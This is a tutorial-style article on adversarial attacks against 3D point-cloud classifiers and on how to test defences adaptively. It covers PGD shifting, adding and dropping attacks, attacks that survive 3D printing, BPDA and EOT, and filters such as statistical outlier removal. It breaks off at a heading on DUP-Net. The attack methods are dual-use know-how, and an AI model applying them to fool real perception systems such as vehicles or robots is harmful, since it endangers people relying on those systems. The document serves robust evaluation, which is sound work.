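# Defending 3D point-cloud classifiers against adversarial attacks

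## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and how they are attacked

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surface of an object or scene. Depth cameras produce point clouds directly, as do LiDAR scanners, which measure distance with laser pulses. Software can also sample a point cloud from a 3D computer model. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a point cloud and returns a label, such as "chair" or "airplane". Self-driving cars, drones and robots use this kind of data to recognise what is around them.

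Like image classifiers, point-cloud classifiers can mislabel an object after small, deliberate changes to the input, even when a person would still recognise the object. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it is called an attack. Some defences clean the cloud before the network receives it, others change how the network learns, and a few come with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. The test of any defence is how accurate the classifier remains when the attacker knows how the defence works.

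### A set without an order

An image stores its pixels on a grid, so a pixel's place in the file gives its location in the picture. A point cloud has no grid, and although a computer has to store the points in some order, that order carries no information about the object. A cloud of N points has N! possible orders. For 1,024 points, the usual size in this field, that is a number with more than 2,600 digits. Nobody can train a network on all of these orders, so the network has to be designed to give the same output for any of them.

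*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) compared several designs on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects in 40 classes. An ordinary network that took the coordinates as one long unsorted list reached 24.2% accuracy. Sorting the points first raised this to only 45.0%, because no sorting rule is stable, so a tiny movement can send a point to a very different place in the list. A recurrent network, which takes the points one after another, reached 78.5%. The best results came from symmetric functions, whose output doesn't depend on the order of their inputs. Averaging over the points gave 83.8%, and taking the maximum gave 87.1%.

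### PointNet, step by step

PointNet first uses a small network to predict a 3×3 matrix, which it applies to the whole cloud to bring objects into a common orientation. A similar step later aligns the features. Accuracy on ModelNet40 rises from 87.1% without these steps to 89.2% with both.

The core of the network is simpler. A multi-layer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) turns the three coordinates of one point into 1,024 numbers, its features. Every point goes through the same perceptron with the same weights, and no point has any influence on another at this stage. Maximum pooling then takes the largest value of each feature over all the points, which leaves a single vector of 1,024 numbers for the whole object. A final classifier, with layers of 512 and 256 units, converts this vector into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label. In symbols, with S for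 the cloud, h for the shared perceptron and γ for the final classifier:

$$f(S) = \gamma\left(\max_{x \in S} h(x)\right)$$

A toy example with five points, each with three features, shows what pooling does. The final classifier computes the "chair" score as feature 1 plus feature 2 and the "table" score as twice feature 3.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
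| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

"Chair" scores 1.7 and "table" 1.4, so the network labels the cloud "chair". The three maxima come from A, B and E, so deleting C and D changes nothing. Deleting A and B instead lowers the first two maxima to 0.7 and 0.6, and "table" then scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3. An attacker can also move only C, until its third feature reaches 0.9. This raises the "table" score to 1.8 and changes the label to "table", although C did not affect the original scores. With average pooling, the same move would leave "chair" ahead, 0.92 to 0.88, because one point among five shifts the average by only a fifth of its own change. In a cloud of 1,024 points, it would shift the average by only 1/1,024 of its change, but under maximum pooling a single extreme point still sets the value. Some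 defences therefore replace maximum pooling.

Qi and colleagues called the points that determine the pooled vector the critical point set, and proved that the set can be no larger than the number of features in that vector. The standard network has 1,024 features and takes 1,024 points as input, so the bound alone allows every point to be critical. In their visualisations, though, the critical points form a sparse skeleton of the object. They presented this as a source of robustness, and it does help against random damage, but an attacker can choose which points to delete. In their tests, deleting half the points reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when the remaining points were chosen to be far apart, and by 3.8 when they were chosen at random.

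### DGCNN and PCT

PointNet processes each point independently, so it misses local geometry, such as whether a point sits on a flat panel or a thin leg. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which captures this geometry with an operation called EdgeConv. For a point $x_i$ and each of its 20 nearest neighbours $x_j$, a small shared network computes a set of edge features from the position $x_i$ and the difference $x_j - x_i$. The maximum over the neighbours becomes the new feature vector of $x_i$. PointNet is the special case in which no point has neighbours. DGCNN applies EdgeConv in four layers. The first layer finds neighbours by distance in space, and each later layer finds new ones by distance between features, so points on two table legs can become neighbours in a deep layer even though the legs stand far apart. The network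 scores 92.9% on ModelNet40, compared with 92.2% when the neighbour graph is fixed.

PCT, short for Point Cloud Transformer, uses attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. Each point gets a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The match between one point's query and another's key determines how much of the second point's value flows to the first, so any point can affect any other at any distance. *PCT* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020) makes two changes to standard attention. The first is to pass on the difference between a point's features and its attention output, instead of the output itself. The second is to group the points with their neighbours before attention begins, which for classification reduces the cloud to 512 and then 256 representative points. Plain attention reached 91.0% accuracy on ModelNet40, the first change raised this to 92.0%, and both together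 reached 93.2%.

When an attacker moves a point, the networks differ in how far the effect spreads before pooling. In PointNet, only that point's features change. In DGCNN, the features of nearby points also change, and the lists of neighbors may change too. In PCT, the move can affect every representative point at once. All three networks end by pooling over the points.

### Shifting, adding and dropping points

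An image attacker changes pixel values. A point-cloud attacker can move existing points (a shifting attack), insert new ones (an adding attack) or delete some (a dropping attack). Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, gave all three a common form based on projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, meaning one with full access to the model and its gradients. The shifting version repeats this update:

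$$x_{s+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x_s + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_s} L(x_s, y; F)\right)\right), \qquad x_0 = x + U(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

Here x is the original cloud, $x_s$ is the attacked cloud after s steps, F is the network, and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to y. The gradient ∇L has one entry per coordinate, which is positive if increasing that coordinate would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every coordinate moves by the step size α. The projection Π then pulls any coordinate that has left the permitted region $x+\mathcal{S}$ back into it. In this region, every coordinate is within the budget ε of its original value. The attack starts from the original cloud plus uniform random noise U of at most ε.

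Sun and colleagues scale each cloud to the range from −1 to 1 and set ε to 0.05, because at that size even people come close to misidentifying the objects. An attack can move a coordinate of 0.300 anywhere between 0.250 and 0.350. The researchers test with PGD-200, which takes 200 steps of 0.005, enough to cross the permitted interval ten times.

Their adding attack copies 100 of the existing points, jitters the copies and applies the same update only to them. Their dropping attack has no spatial budget. It ranks the points by saliency, an estimate of how much the correct answer depends on each point, then deletes the top five and re-ranks the rest, repeating until 100 are gone. They treat shifting as the main threat because they found it the most powerful and consider the other two easier to detect.

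Without a defence, PGD-200 reduces PointNet's accuracy from 88.0% to 0.0%, PCT's from 91.9% to 0.0%, and DGCNN's from 91.3% to 2.9%.

### The first attacks

Point-cloud attacks are a few years older than this common form. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked PointNet with targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. They did not fix a budget. They looked for the smallest change that works, by minimising

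$$\max\left(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\right) + \lambda D(x, x')$$

where x′ is the attacked cloud, $Z(x')_i$ the network's score for class i, t the target class and D a measure of how far x′ is from x. The first term reaches zero once the target class has the highest score. The weight λ sets the price of distance, and a search over ten values of it gives the least visible attack that still succeeds.

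The experiment used 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes of ModelNet40. Each object was attacked nine times, once to make the classifier assign it to each of the other classes, for a total of 2,250 attacks. Shifting the points succeeded every time, with an average total movement of 0.30 for objects inside a ball of radius 1.

To add points, Xiang and colleagues placed new ones exactly on top of critical points and let the optimisation push them outwards. Copies that barely moved did not count as added. This attack also succeeded every time, with an average of 51 or 88 added points, depending on the distance measure. The task was harder when the attacker could add only one to three compact clusters of 32 points. One cluster succeeded in 78.8% of cases and three in 99.3%. Adding three miniature airplanes of 64 points each near the object succeeded in 97.3%. Xiang and colleagues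 did not allow the attacker to remove points, because they wanted the cloud to keep covering the surface, and they left open how an attacker could place free-floating points in the real world.

The adversarial examples made by Xiang and colleagues worked poorly on other networks. Clouds shifted to fool PointNet caused errors in only 1.9% of cases on DGCNN, and in 5.5% on a second PointNet trained from a different random start. Adversarial clusters transferred better, at 16.9% and 48.3%. The researchers thought defences could exploit this poor transfer. The benefit is probably limited, because an attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past one network's decision boundary, and an attacker with access to the real target does not need a substitute.

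### Keeping the surface smooth, and surviving the printer

Early attacks tend to leave stray points off the object's surface, which look wrong to a person and are easy to filter out. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, avoided this by projecting every moved point back onto the mesh triangle it was sampled from. This leaves the object's shape unchanged and alters only the density of points on it. The attack still fooled PointNet on 26.0% of the ModelNet40 objects that PointNet had classified correctly, compared with 90.1% without the projection.

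An attack that slides points along the surface leaves the surface intact, so sampling new points from it gives a clean cloud. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) therefore aimed to make the surface itself adversarial in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*. Their method, GeoA3, projects each movement onto the direction perpendicular to the surface, so that the optimisation bends the surface. They tested it by rebuilding a mesh (a surface made of triangles) from the attacked cloud and sampling new points from that mesh. They also 3D-printed the mesh and scanned the print.

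Rebuilding a mesh from points introduces errors that lower the attack's success rate. Mesh Attack, introduced in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), avoids this step by moving the mesh's vertices directly. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mesh Attack succeeds more often than GeoA3 but produces visible distortions and surfaces that pass through themselves.

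Miao and colleagues' attack, ε-ISO, penalises changes in Gaussian curvature, a measure of how strongly a surface bends at a point. (The ε in the name is unrelated to the coordinate budget.) On a mesh, they calculate the curvature at a corner as 2π minus the sum of the triangle angles that meet there, divided by the surrounding area. A flat panel has zero curvature even when stretched to twice its length, so the curvature penalty alone would not prevent that distortion. The attack therefore adds penalties on edge lengths and on how far each corner lies from the centre of its neighbours. To keep the attack effective when the viewpoint changes, the attacker searches for the rotations and other transformations that weaken it most and optimises against those, whereas earlier work averaged over random ones. Miao and colleagues report higher success rates than the earlier physical attacks and, as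 in the earlier work, confirmed the effect on printed and re-scanned objects.

*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) cites several shape-preserving attacks, including a shape-invariant one from 2022 and curvature-invariant and symmetry-aware ones from 2024. Its own method varies the step size and attacks random parts of the cloud. Other attackers bend the whole object through a surrounding cage of control points, or generate the altered cloud with a diffusion model.

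### Three different limits on the attacker

A claim of robustness means little without a limit on what the attacker may do, and the literature uses three limits that are easy to confuse. The L∞ limit, the budget ε, caps the largest change to any single coordinate. The L2 limit caps the total movement, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The L0 limit caps the number of points that change, regardless of how far they move.

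A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates. If an attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε = 0.05, the total movement is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77. The table compares this with a total-movement limit of 0.30 (the average in Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack) and with a limit of ten points that may go anywhere in the cube from −1 to 1.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest move of one coordinate | Largest total movement (L2) | Most points changed |
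|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 1,024 |
| Total movement of 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1,024 |
| Ten points | 2.00 | 10.95 | 10 |

An attack can stay within any one of these limits and still exceed another. An attacker allowed a total movement of 0.30 can move a single point six times further than ε = 0.05 permits, or spread the movement evenly over the cloud at about 0.005 per coordinate, a tenth of ε. A proof that covers changes to ten points does not cover an ordinary PGD attack, which moves nearly every point in the cloud. A proof that limits total movement would have to hold up to 2.77 to cover every attack within ε = 0.05, which is about nine times the movement Xiang and colleagues needed on average to fool an undefended PointNet.

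Liu and colleagues' measurements show the same gap in practice for PointNet on a 16-class subset of ModelNet40. An attack that could move every point caused errors on 74.2% of objects, with an average total movement of 0.6. Another attack moved the single most influential point by 0.5 along every axis in each of ten rounds. It caused errors on 40.9% of objects, with an average total movement of 2.6. The second attack's average total movement was more than four times as large, yet it left at least 1,014 points in place.

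Attacks that add or drop points need other distance measures, because L2 and L∞ compare clouds point by point and require equal numbers of points. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) describes two common substitutes, both built on the squared distance from a point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values, and the Chamfer distance is their sum or average. When Xiang and colleagues penalised the Chamfer distance instead of the Hausdorff distance, their attack added fewer points but left more obvious outliers, since an average can stay small despite a few large values.

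### Test sets and measures of accuracy

Most results in this field come from ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-drawn models, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from each model. The objects are complete and free of sensor noise. Some classes have far more models than others, and some, such as chair and stool, are hard even for people to tell apart, which is why Liu and colleagues picked out their subset of 16 more distinct classes. Error rates on such a subset are not comparable with those on the full set.

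ScanObjectNN contains objects from 15 classes, scanned in real indoor scenes, and is much harder to classify than ModelNet40. When Sun and colleagues trained a DGCNN on attacked examples, it correctly classified 90.6% of unattacked objects in ModelNet40 and 74.4% in ScanObjectNN. Testing a defence only on ModelNet40 therefore doesn't show how well it works on scanned data.

Clean accuracy is the share of test objects that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated limit. Many papers instead report the attack's success rate, often counting only the objects that the network classified correctly before the attack. For example, Liu and colleagues' strongest attack on their PointNet succeeded on 90.1% of such objects. Since the network had classified around 90% of ModelNet40 correctly, its robust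 accuracy was roughly 9%.

Certified accuracy is the share of objects that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no attack within the limit changes the answer. For one network and one limit, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any particular attack

Robust accuracy measured under attack can only fall as attackers improve. A robust accuracy of 60% under PGD means that PGD failed on 60% of the objects, but a better attack may succeed on some of them. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, often do. Certified accuracy holds against every attack within its limit, including attacks not yet invented, but it may be low only because the proof method is crude.

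## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

An attack on a defended network can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit, or because one exists and the attack didn't find it. Both outcomes raise the measured robust accuracy. An adaptive test is meant to search well enough that a failed attack is evidence that no such example exists.

Many defences have only made adversarial examples harder to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient obfuscation, which makes the attacker's gradients useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Most of the test procedure comes from such work on images,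 but it carries over to point clouds because PGD perturbs coordinates the same way it perturbs pixel values.

### Fixing the limit and attacking the whole pipeline

The tester first states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For a point cloud, this includes whether any wrong label counts as a success, how far each coordinate may move, and whether the attacker may add or drop points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which is known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output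 from the observed one.

Slowness is no protection either. If one defence takes ten seconds to break and another takes one, Athalye and colleagues consider them equally robust.

The next step is to attack the whole pipeline. Many defences put a cleaning step g in front of a classifier f, so the system computes f(g(x)). The attacker needs the gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to the original points. Attacking f alone and then passing the results through g tests only whether g disrupts clouds that were made without accounting for it. When g is differentiable, backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients, layer by layer from output to input) also works through g, and PGD needs no change.

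### Steps without useful gradients

Suppose a defence rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.1, so that 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 all become 0.3. Small movements then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. But an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move a coordinate from 0.32 to 0.37, which rounds to 0.4. The rounding turns a movement of 0.05 into a change of 0.1 at the classifier's input, so this defence can make the network easier to fool even though PGD fails against it.

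Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, which computes the prediction. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that gives similar outputs. A cleaning step usually returns something close to its input, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

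$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.3 and applies it to the coordinate at 0.32. If a larger value raises the loss, the attacker raises the coordinate by 0.005 per step, and once it passes 0.35 the classifier receives 0.4. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack may need more steps. The attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became far weaker or failed.

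A filter that deletes points needs a slightly different approximation. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) represents such a filter as a mask, with a 1 for each point it keeps and a 0 for each point it deletes. The gradient then flows through the remaining points.

### Random choices inside the defence

Other defences make a random choice for every input. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) includes one, simple random sampling, in its tests. This defence deletes 500 points before classification. In a cloud of 1,024 points, each gradient therefore has no entry for almost half the points, and the next gradient omits a different random set of 500.

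The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker runs the defence several times on the same cloud and averages the gradients. If $f(x; r)$ is the system's output when its random choices are r, and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are k separate draws, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\left[f(x; r)\right] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_k)}{k}$$

With ten draws, the chance that simple random sampling deletes a given point every time is (500/1,024)¹⁰, or about 0.0008, so on average fewer than one point in the cloud is left without a gradient.

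Ten draws were also enough against an image defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%, whereas its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging also defeated a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. The designers of that defence had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible.

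Where a step has no useful gradient and is also random, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA.

### Choosing the loss and searching thoroughly

If a defence contains a detector, a threshold or a mask that the ordinary classification loss barely reflects, the attacker adds a term for that component to the loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that the choice of loss matters a great deal. They require the loss to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can end at an input that the network still classifies correctly. They also advise leaving out terms that the attack doesn't need and concentrating on the one or two components whose failure is enough to defeat the defence.

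Attacks on defences that detect adversarial inputs have often used a different objective. The attacker picks an ordinary object from another class and changes the input until its features at some inner layer match that object's. A detector that examines those features then has little evidence of an attack.

With the loss chosen, the attacker runs PGD for many steps from several random starting points. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps as a check. If more attacks then succeed, the shorter search had not finished, and the reported robust accuracy was too high. An object should count as robust only if every attempt against it fails. Suppose one attack fools objects 1 to 6 in a test set of ten, and another fools objects 5 to 10. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but every object is fooled by at least one of them, so the robust accuracy is zero.

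The last step is to repeat the test with attacks that need no gradients from the network. SPSA and NES estimate a gradient by making random changes to the input and measuring how the class scores change. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label, and it moves along the border between the correct class and a wrong one to find an adversarial example closer to the original input. These attacks require many queries, and on a network with useful gradients they should do worse than PGD. They also tend to fail against randomised defences, so failure there is weak evidence of robustness.

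### Signs of gradient obfuscation

Some results should be impossible if the attacker's search works properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to improve the result, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and knows more.
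- Accuracy stays above zero under a very large budget. In clouds scaled to the range from −1 to 1, a budget of 2 allows every point to go anywhere, so the attacker can turn a chair into an airplane.
- Random changes fool the network where gradients fail. If 100,000 random samples within the limit include an adversarial example, an attack that follows the gradient should have found one too.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success. Every change permitted under the smaller budget is still permitted, and there are many new ones.

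One of the seven obfuscating defences clearly shows the black-box sign. It replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros and also used adversarial training. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but examples copied from another network reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

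Sun and colleagues ran a similar check on an adversarially trained PointNet. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was 72.8% under a single-step attack, 24.3% under a 200-step iterative attack, and between 53.4% and 69.2% under three black-box attacks. The iterative attack lowered accuracy most, which does not suggest gradient obfuscation. But the black-box attacks had only 2,000 queries per object, fewer than the 3,072 coordinates in a cloud, and might have been weaker than the iterative attack even if gradients were obfuscated. *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested its own diffusion-based defence with sixteen attacks, later reported gradient obfuscation in adversarially trained point-cloud models.

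### A worked example: GvG-PointNet++

*Self-Robust 3D Point Recognition via Gather-Vector Guidance* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced GvG-PointNet++, a defence based on the observation that a small part of an object reveals roughly where the object's centre is. The neck of a bottle, for example, belongs above the centre. Small adversarial changes tend to leave the true centre in place but can disturb the network's estimate of it. A bad estimate can therefore be a warning that someone has tampered with that part of the cloud.

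The defence builds on PointNet++, which applies small PointNets to neighbourhoods of points and combines the results in stages. The last of these stages produces 128 local features, each describing one region of the object. For the region with centre $x_{ci}$, GvG-PointNet++ also predicts a gather vector $v_i$, an arrow that should lead from the region to the centre of the whole object. The predicted object centre is $c_i = x_{ci} + v_i$. The true centre $c_g$ is the origin, because of the way the clouds are scaled. The network keeps or masks the local feature $f_i$ according to

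$$M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert c_g - c_i \rVert < r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and passes only the products $f_i M_i$ to the classifier. The threshold r is 0.08.

For a region centred at (0.50, 0.20, 0.00) on a clean cloud, the network might predict the gather vector (−0.48, −0.17, 0.03). Adding the two gives a predicted centre of (0.02, 0.03, 0.03), which is 0.047 from the origin, so the mask keeps the feature. If an attack changes the vector to (−0.42, −0.15, 0.03), the predicted centre moves to (0.08, 0.05, 0.03), which is 0.099 from the origin, and the mask removes the feature.

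During training, the network minimises the usual classification loss plus a gather loss, which measures how far the 128 predictions are from the true centre:

$$L_{gather} = \sum_{i=1}^{128} \lVert c_i - c_g \rVert_1$$

Dong and colleagues reported that an iterative white-box attack succeeded 75.69% of the time with the defence and 94.37% without it. The attack tried only to increase the classification loss. Each mask value is either 0 or 1 and rarely changes when points move slightly, so this loss gives the attacker no gradient for influencing which features the mask keeps. Features that the attacker has altered can disappear at the next step.

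Sun and colleagues trained their own GvG-PointNet++ on ModelNet40 and attacked it in two further ways. Their combined attack maximises

$$L_{adv} = L_{class} - \beta L_{gather}$$

where $L_{class}$ is the classification loss. The attacker tries to cause a wrong label while keeping the gather vectors accurate, so that the mask lets the altered features through. A ten-step search sets the weight β.

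The other attack ignores the label and maximises the gather loss. As the predicted centres move away from the origin, the mask removes features until too few remain to classify the object. The threshold r makes this easy, because moving all the points in a region by 0.05 along each axis shifts the region's centre by 0.087. This is more than r, so the predicted centre would leave the permitted zone even if the gather vector stayed the same.

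The table gives the accuracy after each attack. The first four columns of results are for PGD-200 with a limit on how far each coordinate can move. The last three are for attacks that limit total movement (L2) to δ√(3n) for a cloud of n points. With 1,024 points, those limits are 4.43, 8.87 and 17.74.

| Loss attacked | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | δ = 0.08 | δ = 0.16 | δ = 0.32 |
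|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 30.6% | 21.4% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 25.2% | 16.9% | 15.4% |
| Combined | 20.1% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Gather only | 17.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

At ε = 0.05, accuracy is 5.4% under the classification loss, 2.2% under the combined loss and 0.0% under the gather loss alone. The gather attack is the strongest at every coordinate budget. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the budget giving every point the same allowance, which lets the attacker disturb many gather vectors at once. Under an L2 budget, the attack mostly moves the points with the largest gradients and reaches fewer regions, and the two adaptive attacks perform about equally well.

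The L2 results also show one of the signs of obfuscation. Under the classification loss, doubling the limit from 8.87 to 17.74 lowers accuracy only from 16.9% to 15.4%. The larger limit lets the attack move every coordinate by 0.32 in a space 2 units wide, so it should not fail on 15% of objects.

Even the adaptive L2 attacks overstate the defence's remaining accuracy. Any change within ε = 0.05 has a total movement of at most 2.77, so it also satisfies all three L2 limits. The gather attack at ε = 0.05 reduced accuracy to 0.0%, so the worst-case accuracy on the same objects must also be 0.0% under each L2 limit. The table shows 2.1% to 8.5% because the L2 attacks missed adversarial examples that are known to exist. This may be partly because they took 50 steps instead of 200.

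### Why examples from an undefended model overstate a defence

An easier test is to generate adversarial examples on an ordinary classifier and feed them to the defended one. This test is especially unreliable for point clouds because, as Xiang and colleagues found, their adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* reports that an attack called 3D-Adv succeeded on nearly every object against the network it was made for, but usually on only 1% to 3% against other networks. Replacing one undefended network with another would therefore look like a nearly perfect defence under this test.

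Adversarial examples that stop just past one network's decision boundary are also fragile, and a little noise or a few missing points can make them fail. A defence can score far higher on examples made against the bare classifier than under an attack that takes the defence into account. DUP-Net, which filters and then upsamples the cloud, kept 84.5% accuracy against examples made on the bare classifier, but 0.0% when Sun and colleagues attacked the full pipeline.

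Some attacks transfer much better. *NoPain* (2025) needs no access to the target model, and it fooled all four networks in its tests at high rates. In the same comparison, a white-box attack transferred worse than black-box attacks that also relied on a substitute model. If a transfer attack breaks a defence, the defence has failed, because an attacker who knew more could have done at least as well. A defence that withstands the attack has met only what Carlini and colleagues call the absolute bare minimum.

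Adversarial examples made on a substitute model are still useful for detecting gradient obfuscation, because making them doesn't require the defended network's gradients. The substitute should resemble the defended model as closely as possible and misclassify the examples with high confidence.

### What a passed test leaves unproved

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers'. For most of the thirteen, they reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. A reported adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works until the reader knows how the attack dealt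 with each part of it.

Standard suites of attacks have the same weakness. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles attacks for a given defence from known components. On ten of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a widely used fixed suite. On the other 14, it was about as strong or stronger. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. These results suggest that part of the work can be, although the program can only search among the components its designers gave it.

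Passing a checklist doesn't prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the defender has to show that none does, and no finite number of failed attacks can show that. A network that withstands every known attack at ε = 0.05 may still fail when someone rotates the object or deletes a hundred points.

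## Filtering outliers and rebuilding the surface

The simplest defences clean the cloud before classification and leave the classifier unchanged, so they can be added to any trained network. In an early test on their 16-class subset, Liu and colleagues removed outlying points before PointNet classified the cloud, which cut the error rate under their strongest attack from 74.2% to 16.2%. They concluded that point-cloud networks are easier to defend than image networks. But their attack formulas did not account for the outlier removal.

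### Deleting points at random

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random, usually 500 of the 1,024. It removes real and altered points at about the same rate, so about half of the attacker's changes survive. Removing the other half often restores the right label if the attack made only the smallest change that would fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the sampling can average gradients over several random draws.

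### Statistical outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) is more selective. It began as a way to clean raw 3D scans, and it assumes that the points of a real object cover the surface fairly evenly. A point unusually far from its neighbours is therefore suspect. For each point $x_i$, the filter computes the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{knn}(x_i,\,k)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

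It then takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole cloud, and keeps only the points with

$$d_i < \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

*DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) sets k = 2 and α = 1.1. For example, suppose points A, B, C, D and E lie in a row on a flat panel, 0.10 apart, and an attacker adds a point F directly above C, 0.30 from the panel. F's two nearest neighbours are C, 0.300 away, and either B or D, both 0.316 away, so its mean distance is 0.308.

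| | Without F | F at 0.30 | F at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance for A and E | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Mean distance for B, C and D | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mean distance for F | – | 0.308 | 0.138 |
| μ | 0.120 | 0.151 | 0.123 |
| σ | 0.0245 | 0.0736 | 0.0234 |
| Cut at μ + 1.1σ | 0.147 | 0.232 | 0.149 |
| Points deleted | A and E | F | A and E |

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes the attacker's point F when it is 0.30 above the panel. When the attacker lowers F to 0.12, SOR keeps it and deletes the two real points at the ends of the row.

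SOR also deletes those end points when there is no attack. The cutoff depends on the cloud's own distances, so some points nearly always lie beyond it. If the distances in a cloud of 1,024 points followed a normal distribution, SOR with α = 1.1 would delete about 140 points.

The filter can also fail to remove added points that sit close together. With k = 2, three such points are each other's nearest neighbours, so their mean distances are small and the filter keeps all three, however far they are from the object.

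Isolated points are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues took 300 attacked clouds and marked the 4% of points ranked as most altered. In most clouds, these points made up a larger share of the points deleted by statistical outlier removal (SOR) than of those deleted by simple random sampling (SRS).

### DUP-Net: filter, then upsample

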